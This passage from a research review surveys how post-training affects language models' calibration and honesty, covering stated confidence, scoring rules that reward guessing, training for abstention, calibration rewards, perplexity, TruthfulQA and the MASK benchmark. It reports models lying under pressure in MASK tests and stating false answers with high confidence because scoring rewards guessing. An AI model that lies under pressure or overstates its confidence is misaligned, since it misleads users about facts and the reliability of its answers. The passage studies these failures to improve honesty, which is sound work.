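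Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that assistants state higher confidence in an answer when it is presented as their own. They showed assistants a question with one of its possible answers, placed either in the assistant's turn or in the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer was in the assistant's turn, the stated percentages were on average 18 points higher, with differences ranging from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for Qwen3 30B. On a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the average difference was 27 points.

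Moving the answer to the user's turn also reduced the ECE. But the models had to rate all four options, three of which were always wrong, so anything that lowered an overconfident model's ratings would have reduced the error, even if the model judged the answers no better. The same design explains why stated percentages did so badly in this study, with ECEs of 0.41 to 0.71 for assistants in the chat format, when Tian and colleagues had found stated confidence fairly reliable. A model that rates every option at 80% has an error of 0.55 on this test, even if 80% is a sensible confidence in its preferred answer.

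### Is the uncertainty lost or only rescaled?

If post-training only rescales a model's probabilities, developers can correct them afterwards with a single temperature. In the worked example, returning 98.8% to the original 60% takes a temperature of about 10.9. The same temperature does not correct a question that starts at 90% to 10% with the same reward gap. Training raises the 90% to 99.8%, and a temperature of 10.9 brings it back to only 64%. If the reward favours the less likely answer on a third question, training lowers an initial 60% to 2.7%, and no temperature can restore the original order.

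In principle, someone who knew every reward could recover the base model's probabilities exactly by dividing out the factor e^{r/β}. A single temperature works well only when the differences in reward are roughly proportional to the differences in the base model's log-probabilities. That may have been nearly true of Anthropic's early assistants on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the shift after RLHF varied, and they got better results with a separate temperature for each token.

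AUROC offers another test, because it depends only on how a model's confidence ranks its answers and doesn't change if the confidence is rescaled without altering that ranking. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers to each question from the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied in meaning. AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions. Cox and colleagues call these calibration results, but AUROC measures discrimination, so the chat model's lower scores suggest that post-training removed some information.

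However, the model's probabilities might still contain the information even if 12 samples don't reveal it. If an answer has a probability of 98%, all 12 samples will agree 78% of the time, and will then look the same as samples from a model that is 99.9% sure. Cox and colleagues recovered some of the difference by rewording the question. With two samples from each of six paraphrases, the chat model's AUROC rose to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions, while the base model's barely changed. The chat model's uncertainty had become more dependent on the wording of the question.

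Huang and colleagues report a much larger loss. Using the spread of meanings among sampled answers, they found an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for assistants, which is almost chance. When they resampled the assistants' confident errors, the same false answer kept appearing in 68% of cases. But their sampling method made disagreement less likely. At each step it kept only the most probable tokens that together reached 90%, so any token with a probability of at least 90% was certain to be chosen. The resampling also concentrated on confident errors, where disagreement is already rare. This kind of check can fail badly on assistants, but the AUROC of 0.51 may overstate how much information they have lost.

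Huang and colleagues converted the activity in each layer of Mistral-7B into token probabilities to see where the confidence arises. In confident errors, the wrong answer had almost no lead over its rivals until the last 15% of the layers, where the lead grew to more than 4 points on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 55 to 1. Confident correct answers settled at about the same depth, so the timing didn't distinguish them from errors. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant first computes the correct answer and then replaces it.

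For models that reason before answering, the result depends on whether one measures confidence before or after the reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was poorly calibrated before it began reasoning. After the reasoning, the same model's confidence was a better guide to which attempts to trust than the confidence of models trained in the other ways the study compared. Anyone who used the model's initial confidence to decide whether a question needed more work would therefore have been misled.

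### Stated confidence in frontier models

Recent tests of the leading commercial models mostly rely on stated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions had practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would score 0.1875.

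Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every category. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Its probabilities were usually either about 25% or more than 80%, and most of its miscalibration came from severe overconfidence on questions about physical scenarios and about specific words in well-known texts. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same developer, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

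The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, and a single volunteer is a weak human baseline. Still, the models differ far too much to describe stated overconfidence as a fixed consequence of post-training.

Other tests also found large differences. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests how agents answer questions from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated between 90% and 100% confidence in almost all its answers. On questions with clean evidence, its answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same kind of question and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

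*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors on proof problems of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Some other models' stated confidence was usually off by 70 to 90 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was only 41%, so a model's stated confidence can be well calibrated even on problems it often fails to solve.

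None of these tests includes the base models, so they can't show whether a well calibrated assistant kept what it had learned from prediction or acquired its stated confidence later. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the developers' reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Outside researchers can repeat the GPT-4 comparison only on models whose base versions are public, which is why much of the evidence comes from Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma.

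## Rewards for admitting uncertainty

Much of assistants' overconfidence seems to come from rewards for confident wording, or for correct answers regardless of the model's uncertainty. Developers choose these rewards, so they could instead reward the same base model for admitting what it doesn't know.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an assistant has no idea when Ilse Varga's birthday is, any date it guesses has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this marking, whatever the model believes about the answer. Some response must earn the point, and there are finitely many plausible responses, so at least one has a nonzero chance of being right and a higher expected score than declining.

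"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6.

These scores can affect a model even if developers never train on the benchmarks, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods and model versions. This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much benchmark scores have influenced any particular model.

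A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, set

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

If a wrong answer loses L = t/(1 − t) points, then 1 + L = 1/(1 − t), so L/(1 + L) = t. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points correspond to confidence thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. Giving t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive.

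Exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions should also state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high.

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate near the threshold. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. Under a 9-point penalty, it will answer and lose an average of 2 points per question.

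### Stating the rules to four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to see whether a scoreboard would favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows the average score without the check, then with it.

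| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

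The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the second column from the first gives the error rate. With the check, GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. Most users would probably welcome that change, but a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank GPT-5 lower with the check than without it.

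When the question stated the rule, the check improved all the scores, including accuracy. But accuracy improved through a different procedure. With no penalty, the model had no reason to abstain, so it picked the better of its two answers. Developers could do the same on an ordinary benchmark. With a stated rule, though, one system can use both procedures and has a reason to choose between them.

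Stating the rule also helped without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models therefore had some usable information about which answers were doubtful, but did not fully use it until the prompt stated the rule. Similarly, GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini (16.0% against 20.6%) because it often abstained, but more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%) when both models were prompted to guess.

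The models did much worse at higher penalties. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, and without the consistency check, all four scored below zero, so always replying "I don't know" would have beaten them. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers a model chose to give were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence. The models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

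Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylized and warn against using it to compare the models, since they used default settings and did not equalise costs. They also concede that benchmarks that leave the rule unstated have an advantage, because real users rarely specify a confidence threshold. A choice between "correct", "incorrect" and "abstained" also leaves out useful replies such as "I would guess 12 October". The experiment supports their claim about which methods a scoreboard would favour. They did not train any models, so it is only indirect evidence that better scoreboards would lead to more truthful models.

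### Teaching "I don't know" with log loss

Developers can also teach abstention with the ordinary prediction loss by changing the text that the model has to predict. Predicting "I don't know" for Varga's birthday raises the loss in pretraining, but lowers it if "I don't know" is the target text.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how this lesson could carry over to new questions. When a model trains on questions whose answers it hasn't learned, it can't easily connect each question with its answer. It can still lower the loss with a "blind guess", the single set of probabilities that works best across all the unfamiliar questions. Under log loss, this guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers to those questions. If the answers are birthdays spread evenly over the year, the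 blind guess gives each date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 8.5 bits. If every target is "I don't know", the blind guess is "I don't know", and the loss is almost zero. Kang and colleagues proposed that the model falls back on the same guess when a user asks something unfamiliar.

They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, the correct answer to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions was B half the time and C the other half. On new questions, the model's probabilities approached the same even split as the questions became less familiar.

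They then trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA. The first was trained on the true answer to every question, and it gave false answers more often as questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it increasingly abstained on them. The third was trained on "I don't know" equally often, but for randomly chosen questions, and its abstentions did not depend on how familiar a question was. The "I don't know" answers already on the web are similarly poor training data, since they mark gaps in the writers' knowledge rather than the model's.

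The same pattern appeared with reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, because a random guess among four options averages −1.75. When abstaining scored 0, it increasingly abstained. By the threshold rule, answering is then worthwhile only above 60% confidence.

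For longer texts such as biographies, a second model often has to estimate the reward, and it also guesses when the subject is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues found that overestimated rewards did more harm than underestimated ones. They trained the reward model not to score unfamiliar claims too highly, which made the generated biographies and plot summaries more factual.

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know can make it less accurate on other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S base model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers each time, and called a fact "unknown" if none of the 170 answers was right. During fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more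 slowly than known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly as it learned more unknown facts.

When Gekhman and colleagues trained the model only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on facts it had known very well fell to 56%, compared with 96% when they stopped the training early. Some of the harm spread to other types of question, so learning where a place is located could make the model worse at naming who founded something. A likely explanation is that the model had learned to produce answers that its knowledge didn't support.

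Stopping early avoided most of this harm, as did removing the unknown facts. A third remedy was to keep the unknown questions and change their answers to "I don't know". In a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, this had the following effect on 100 test questions when training stopped early:

| Answers to unknown training questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
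| The true answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |

Long training no longer reduced the accuracy of the answers the model chose to give, which stayed at 61.8%, so more than a third were wrong. Because it abstained, the model still gave nearly seven fewer correct answers per 100 questions. This experiment covered only one model and short factual questions.

The target texts also have to suit the model being trained, because one model may have learned a fact that another hasn't. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million runs of their model to sort questions by how well it could answer them. Training a larger model on the resulting "I don't know" answers could teach it to give that response to questions it can answer.

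In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a mechanism in the company's assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku that is consistent with this account. A signal to decline was active by default when someone asked a question, and signals that responded to familiar people and things suppressed it. A model with this mechanism would decline a question about Varga. The mechanism could fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the requested fact, because the familiar name may suppress the refusal.

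### Paying for an accurate confidence

A model that only learns when to abstain gives users no way to choose a different threshold later. They could choose one if the model attached an accurate confidence to each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train for this by having the model reason, give an answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

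$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The first term is the usual RLVR reward, and the second is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term disappears only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. The remaining p² increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In theory, rewarding calibration therefore doesn't reduce accuracy.

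Log loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, but Damani and colleagues show that it would not work in place of the Brier score. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. With natural-log loss as the penalty, giving that answer with 50% confidence earns an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while giving a deliberately absurd answer with 0% confidence earns 0. With the Brier score as the penalty, the best answer earns an average of 0.25 and the absurd one still earns 0. This problem doesn't arise in pretraining, because the corpus supplies the next token and the model can't choose something easier to predict.

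The reward is also closely related to the rule for abstention. Suppose software gives the model's answer only when q is above a threshold t, and the score is 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is q + (1 − q²)/2 if the model's answer is right and (1 − q²)/2 if it is wrong. Both equal (1 + R)/2, where R is the reward. Training with this reward therefore gives the same incentives as an open rubric whose threshold is drawn at random after the model has stated its confidence.

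Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model would often lack information it needed to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. Expected calibration error (ECE) here compares the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

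| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other tests | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that predicts correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) almost disappeared, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The model's confidence also became informative, with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50 (chance) after training for correctness only. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. When the trained model was told to skip that reasoning, its ECE rose only to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the model trained for correctness lowered its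 ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The results on the other tests were much weaker. The ECE of 0.21 was about half the base model's but still large, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the error on unfamiliar tests is often high. When the model gave different answers to the same question on separate attempts at these tests, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

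### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a single model is trained for both. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, training that lowers its average confidence makes its high-confidence responses rarer, including many correct ones. This is compatible with the result of Damani and colleagues, which concerns the best possible outcome rather than the course of training. The conflict is also easier to avoid when the model states its confidence, because it can give the same answer with a lower number.

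Their solution, DCPO, trains the reasoning and answer in each response only on correctness, and the stated confidence only on a confidence reward. They compare the stated confidence with a mixture of whether that response was right and what share of a group of responses to the same question was right. The group average is a steadier target than a single 0 or 1.

Ma and colleagues compared the methods on five mathematics tests, using Qwen3-8B. DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an expected calibration error of 0.128. The combined reward of Damani and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.5% and a calibration error of 0.139, and ordinary training for correctness had an accuracy of 60.4%. They take this as evidence that the combined reward gives up accuracy for calibration.

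Their own table gives a reason to doubt this, because the 60.4% comes from a prompt that didn't ask for a stated confidence. When the prompt did ask for one, the model trained for correctness scored 57.4%, less than a point above the model trained with the combined reward. The combined-reward model was ahead on three of the five tests and behind only on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. Their ablation is better evidence for separating the rewards. When they removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258.

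DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. Ma and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but their confidence reward is the plain distance between the stated number and the target. Like the plain-distance score for forecasts, this reward can favour extremes. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time on a question, can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones. The average distance is smallest when the model states 0.85, so the reward favours overconfidence, whereas squared distance would favour 0.70, the model's actual accuracy.

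Both methods need a person or program that can identify the correct answers. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model without this information. They had the model write ten responses to each question, ranked these by how strongly it preferred the tokens of its final answer, and trained it to favour the most confident ones. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, this reduced the ECE of Google's small Gemma 2 model from 0.161 to 0.051. On the word problems in GSM8K, Gemma's ECE rose slightly, from 0.122 to 0.125, and a Qwen model's ECE fell only from 0.429 to 0.419.

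The large gain on ARC Easy probably came from correcting underconfidence. Gemma was already right 97% of the time there, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 points of its 16-point error. Any method that made the model more confident would have reduced the rest of the error. A model that is often confidently wrong needs to become less confident, but its confidence alone can't show when that correction is needed.

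### Consistent or correct?

A reward for calibration teaches a model to predict its own success. Researchers call this self-assessment metacognition, though the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) finds little agreement on how to define or measure it. If the predictions are accurate only for questions like those in training, a model might do well on a developer's tests and still mislead users who ask about something else.

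Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from such training. They had ten openly available models estimate, before answering each multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73, though part of this increase might come from reading the estimates from the models' activations instead of asking for them in words.

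They then compared the trained estimates with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives the correct option. Consistency measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong, and is calculated as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 M}$$

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities in bits. A model that spreads its probability evenly has a consistency of 0, and one that puts everything on a single option has a consistency of 1. Suppose a model gives one of four options 91% and the others 3% each. Its consistency is 0.71 whichever option it prefers, but its accuracy is 0.91 if that option is correct and 0.03 if it is not.

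On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often high when the model consistently chose the same wrong answer. It also never fell below 25%, the score for random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

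The arithmetic test was much closer to its training questions than the medical test, and distance from the training data seems to explain the difference. After training on arithmetic, models' confidence tracked accuracy on new arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. Across all the tests, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less like those in training. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned both a general way to detect their own indecision and a record of how well they do on particular subjects, and that only the first carried over to distant topics.

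This may also explain why the calibration reward of Damani and colleagues worked so much better on HotpotQA than elsewhere, though neither study tested that directly. Yax and colleagues used fairly small models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, so larger models that reason before answering might do better.

Consistency is still useful because a capable model is usually right when it strongly favours one answer. The check that Kalai and colleagues used removed more than half of the wrong answers from three of their four models, but it can't remove a false answer that a model gives both times. After the check, GPT-5 was still wrong on about 14% of the questions, presumably because it had given matching false answers in most of those cases.

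Kalai and colleagues argue that it can be easier for a model to recognise its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no Māori can decline a question in the language, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The results of Yax and colleagues suggest that this estimate is hardest to make when the model has learned something false. If it absorbed a myth from thousands of web pages, it may repeat the myth as consistently as a fact. A penalty for errors would then discourage this only if the training included a question about the myth, or a similar one, and marked the answer wrong.

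## Whether lower perplexity goes with more truthful or more honest models

Penalties for errors and rewards for calibration change a model after pretraining. Developers also try to improve the base model by lowering its log loss, using more parameters, more text and longer training. A model with a lower loss may know more, but it could still repeat myths, guess when it doesn't know, or contradict answers it gives elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways at once, so it is largely correlational.

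### Better compressors score higher

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 openly available models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They also measured how well each model compressed new text from the same area, using web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and research papers for mathematics. In each area, models that compressed the text to a smaller size tended to score higher, with a correlation of about −0.95 between compressed size and average benchmark score (−1 would be an exact straight line). For TriviaQA alone the correlation was −0.951, so differences in compression account for about 90% of the variation in scores (0.951 squared).

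Because the models have different vocabularies, Huang and colleagues used bits per character instead of perplexity per token. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) splits this measure into two factors:

$$\text{bits per character} = \text{bits per token} \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of characters}}$$

Suppose one model averages 4 characters per token with a loss of 2 bits per token, and a second averages 5 characters per token with a loss of 2.25 bits per token. The first model has the lower perplexity, 4 against about 4.8. But it needs 0.5 bits per character and the second needs 0.45, so the second compresses better.

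A single perplexity figure means little without the name of the text it was measured on, and the setup also matters. Huang and colleagues gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. They collected text from mid to late 2023, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The correlation became much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code.

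The tests covered only base models. Post-training teaches a model to predict responses to requests, so an assistant may compress web pages worse than its base model does while knowing the same facts. Comparing an assistant with a base model by perplexity would then make the assistant look worse for a reason unrelated to its knowledge.

Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. They gave unusually high probabilities to even the least predictable tokens in the benchmark questions, which suggests that they had trained on some of those questions. Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics correlation. That seems reasonable, but the models' results show that a benchmark score can rise without a matching improvement in compression.

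The correlation doesn't establish that lowering the loss causes a model to know more, because large models trained on plenty of good text tend to have both low losses and high scores. For trivia a direct link is plausible, since a model that has stored a fact can predict the text that states it, but rare facts contribute very little to the average loss. A large difference in loss is therefore a good guide to which of two base models knows more, while a small one could have many other causes. None of the 12 benchmarks tested misconceptions, abstention or honesty.

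### Equal loss, different abilities

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that models with the same loss can still differ in ability. They trained models to fill in a missing token from the words on both sides. The training text was artificial and its true probabilities could be calculated, so they knew the lowest loss any model could reach. Once several models had come very close to that minimum, the researchers adapted them to classification tasks, either by training them further or by training a simple classifier on their internal activations.

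Accuracy on these tasks kept rising with more pretraining after the loss had stopped falling. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models trained normally also did better than models trained with an extra objective meant to make them less useful for other tasks.

Liu and colleagues connect these differences to flatness, or how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones adapted better. They also prove that a standard training algorithm moves towards flat solutions once the loss is near its minimum.

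This is better evidence than a correlation across unrelated models, because the researchers controlled the text and the architecture. But it has limited bearing on truthfulness, because two models that give every token the same probabilities will write any given sentence, true or false, equally often. Their internal differences matter only when someone trains them further or reads their activations. If the result carries over to large models on real text, two base models with equal perplexity could still become assistants of different quality.

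### A proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity recently became part of a policy dispute. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

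Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The correlation Huang and colleagues found gives the proposal some support, at least for base models. Companies would still have to agree on the test text, the context length and a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Kaplan's last objection also fits the evidence on post-training, since rewards for correct answers can raise a model's scores without lowering its loss on ordinary text.

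The proposal and the reply are both about capability, not honesty. A limit on perplexity would apply equally to two models with the same perplexity, even if one answered "I don't know" where the other made up an answer.

### How TruthfulQA aged

The best-known evidence that better predictors might be less truthful comes from *TruthfulQA*, a set of questions about common misconceptions that Lin and colleagues published in 2021. Larger models generally did worse on it. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The best performer, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

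Small models did better partly because they said very little. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. When they asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light. Larger models gave more informative answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. But uninformative answers can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, on which no model did significantly better than random guessing.

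The choice of questions may have exaggerated the trend for GPT-3, because Lin and colleagues filtered them against only the largest version. The same trend in GPT-Neo/J, which the filter didn't target, suggests that the effect was at least partly real.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that among later, even larger models, scores on *TruthfulQA* rise with scale, reversing the earlier trend. The original explanation, that a better predictor is more likely to repeat a popular myth, could still be right, because the newer models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. Many have been through post-training that favours true answers. Lin and colleagues had suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text was more promising than scale, and newer systems with such training did better in their supplementary results. Better prediction may also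 have helped directly. A model trained on many articles debunking superstitions may treat a question about mirrors as the opening of another such article, and continue it with a true answer. The reversal alone doesn't show how much post-training or better prediction contributed.

The test has also become less useful. Its questions were partly tuned to a model from 2020, and the questions and answers have been public for five years, so later training corpora may contain them. Outside checkers disagreed with 6–7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues suspect the checkers were wrong in some of these cases, but errors of that size matter more once the best models score highly.

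High scores are also increasingly a sign that a model has learned which popular claims are myths. Ren and colleagues therefore regard most truthfulness benchmarks as tests of knowledge, and object when developers present them as tests of honesty. They cite a 2023 Anthropic document that defined its honesty evaluations as testing whether models were "providing accurate and factual information". A model could pass such a test by learning more facts, without becoming less likely to contradict what it has learned.

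### Separating lies from mistakes

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead. It has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. The procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a "pressure prompt", in which honesty conflicts with another goal. It might have to write a press statement for an official who would like the figure to be lower.
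2. Without the pressure, they ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. Another language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

If the model gives 11.4% when asked neutrally but writes 5% in the press statement, it has lied, even though its belief is accurate. If it gives 9% in both places, it has been honest despite its inaccurate belief. "Accuracy" in MASK describes the model's beliefs. A model that evades the pressure prompt or has no consistent belief does not count as lying.

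*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of situation. Some prompts involve well-known facts or supply confidential ones. Others test whether the model will stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation on request.

Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. The most capable models tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70% of cases, yet no model in the main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46%. Responses that were neither lies nor clearly honest were evasions, refusals or cases where the model had no consistent belief.

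Ren and colleagues then ranked 27 models from five families by the computing power used to train them. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

The scoring could produce part of the negative correlation. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples with a lie, and a model can't lie about a proposition if it has no belief about it. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about half the propositions and a large one about 90%, and each lies in 40% of the cases where it has a belief. The small model lies in 20% of all examples and the large one in 36%, so their honesty scores are 80% and 64% even though they lie equally often when they have a belief. Ren and colleagues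 find that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Their separate analysis of models' preferences uses a lie rate that leaves out examples without a belief, but the honesty scores they compare with training compute count every example.

More capable models may also be better at playing the role that a prompt assigns, including a dishonest one. The 27 models come from five families and are not independent cases, because models from the same developer share data and training methods. The study supports the conclusion that more training compute did not by itself make these models honest. It is weaker evidence that extra compute made them less honest, and it provides no direct evidence about perplexity, which Ren and colleagues did not measure.

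Their prompt experiments give better evidence about cause. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2% for Llama 2 7B and by 8.8% for Llama 2 13B. The instruction did not change the models' parameters, so their loss on any given text stayed the same. Honesty can therefore change without any change in how well a model predicts text.

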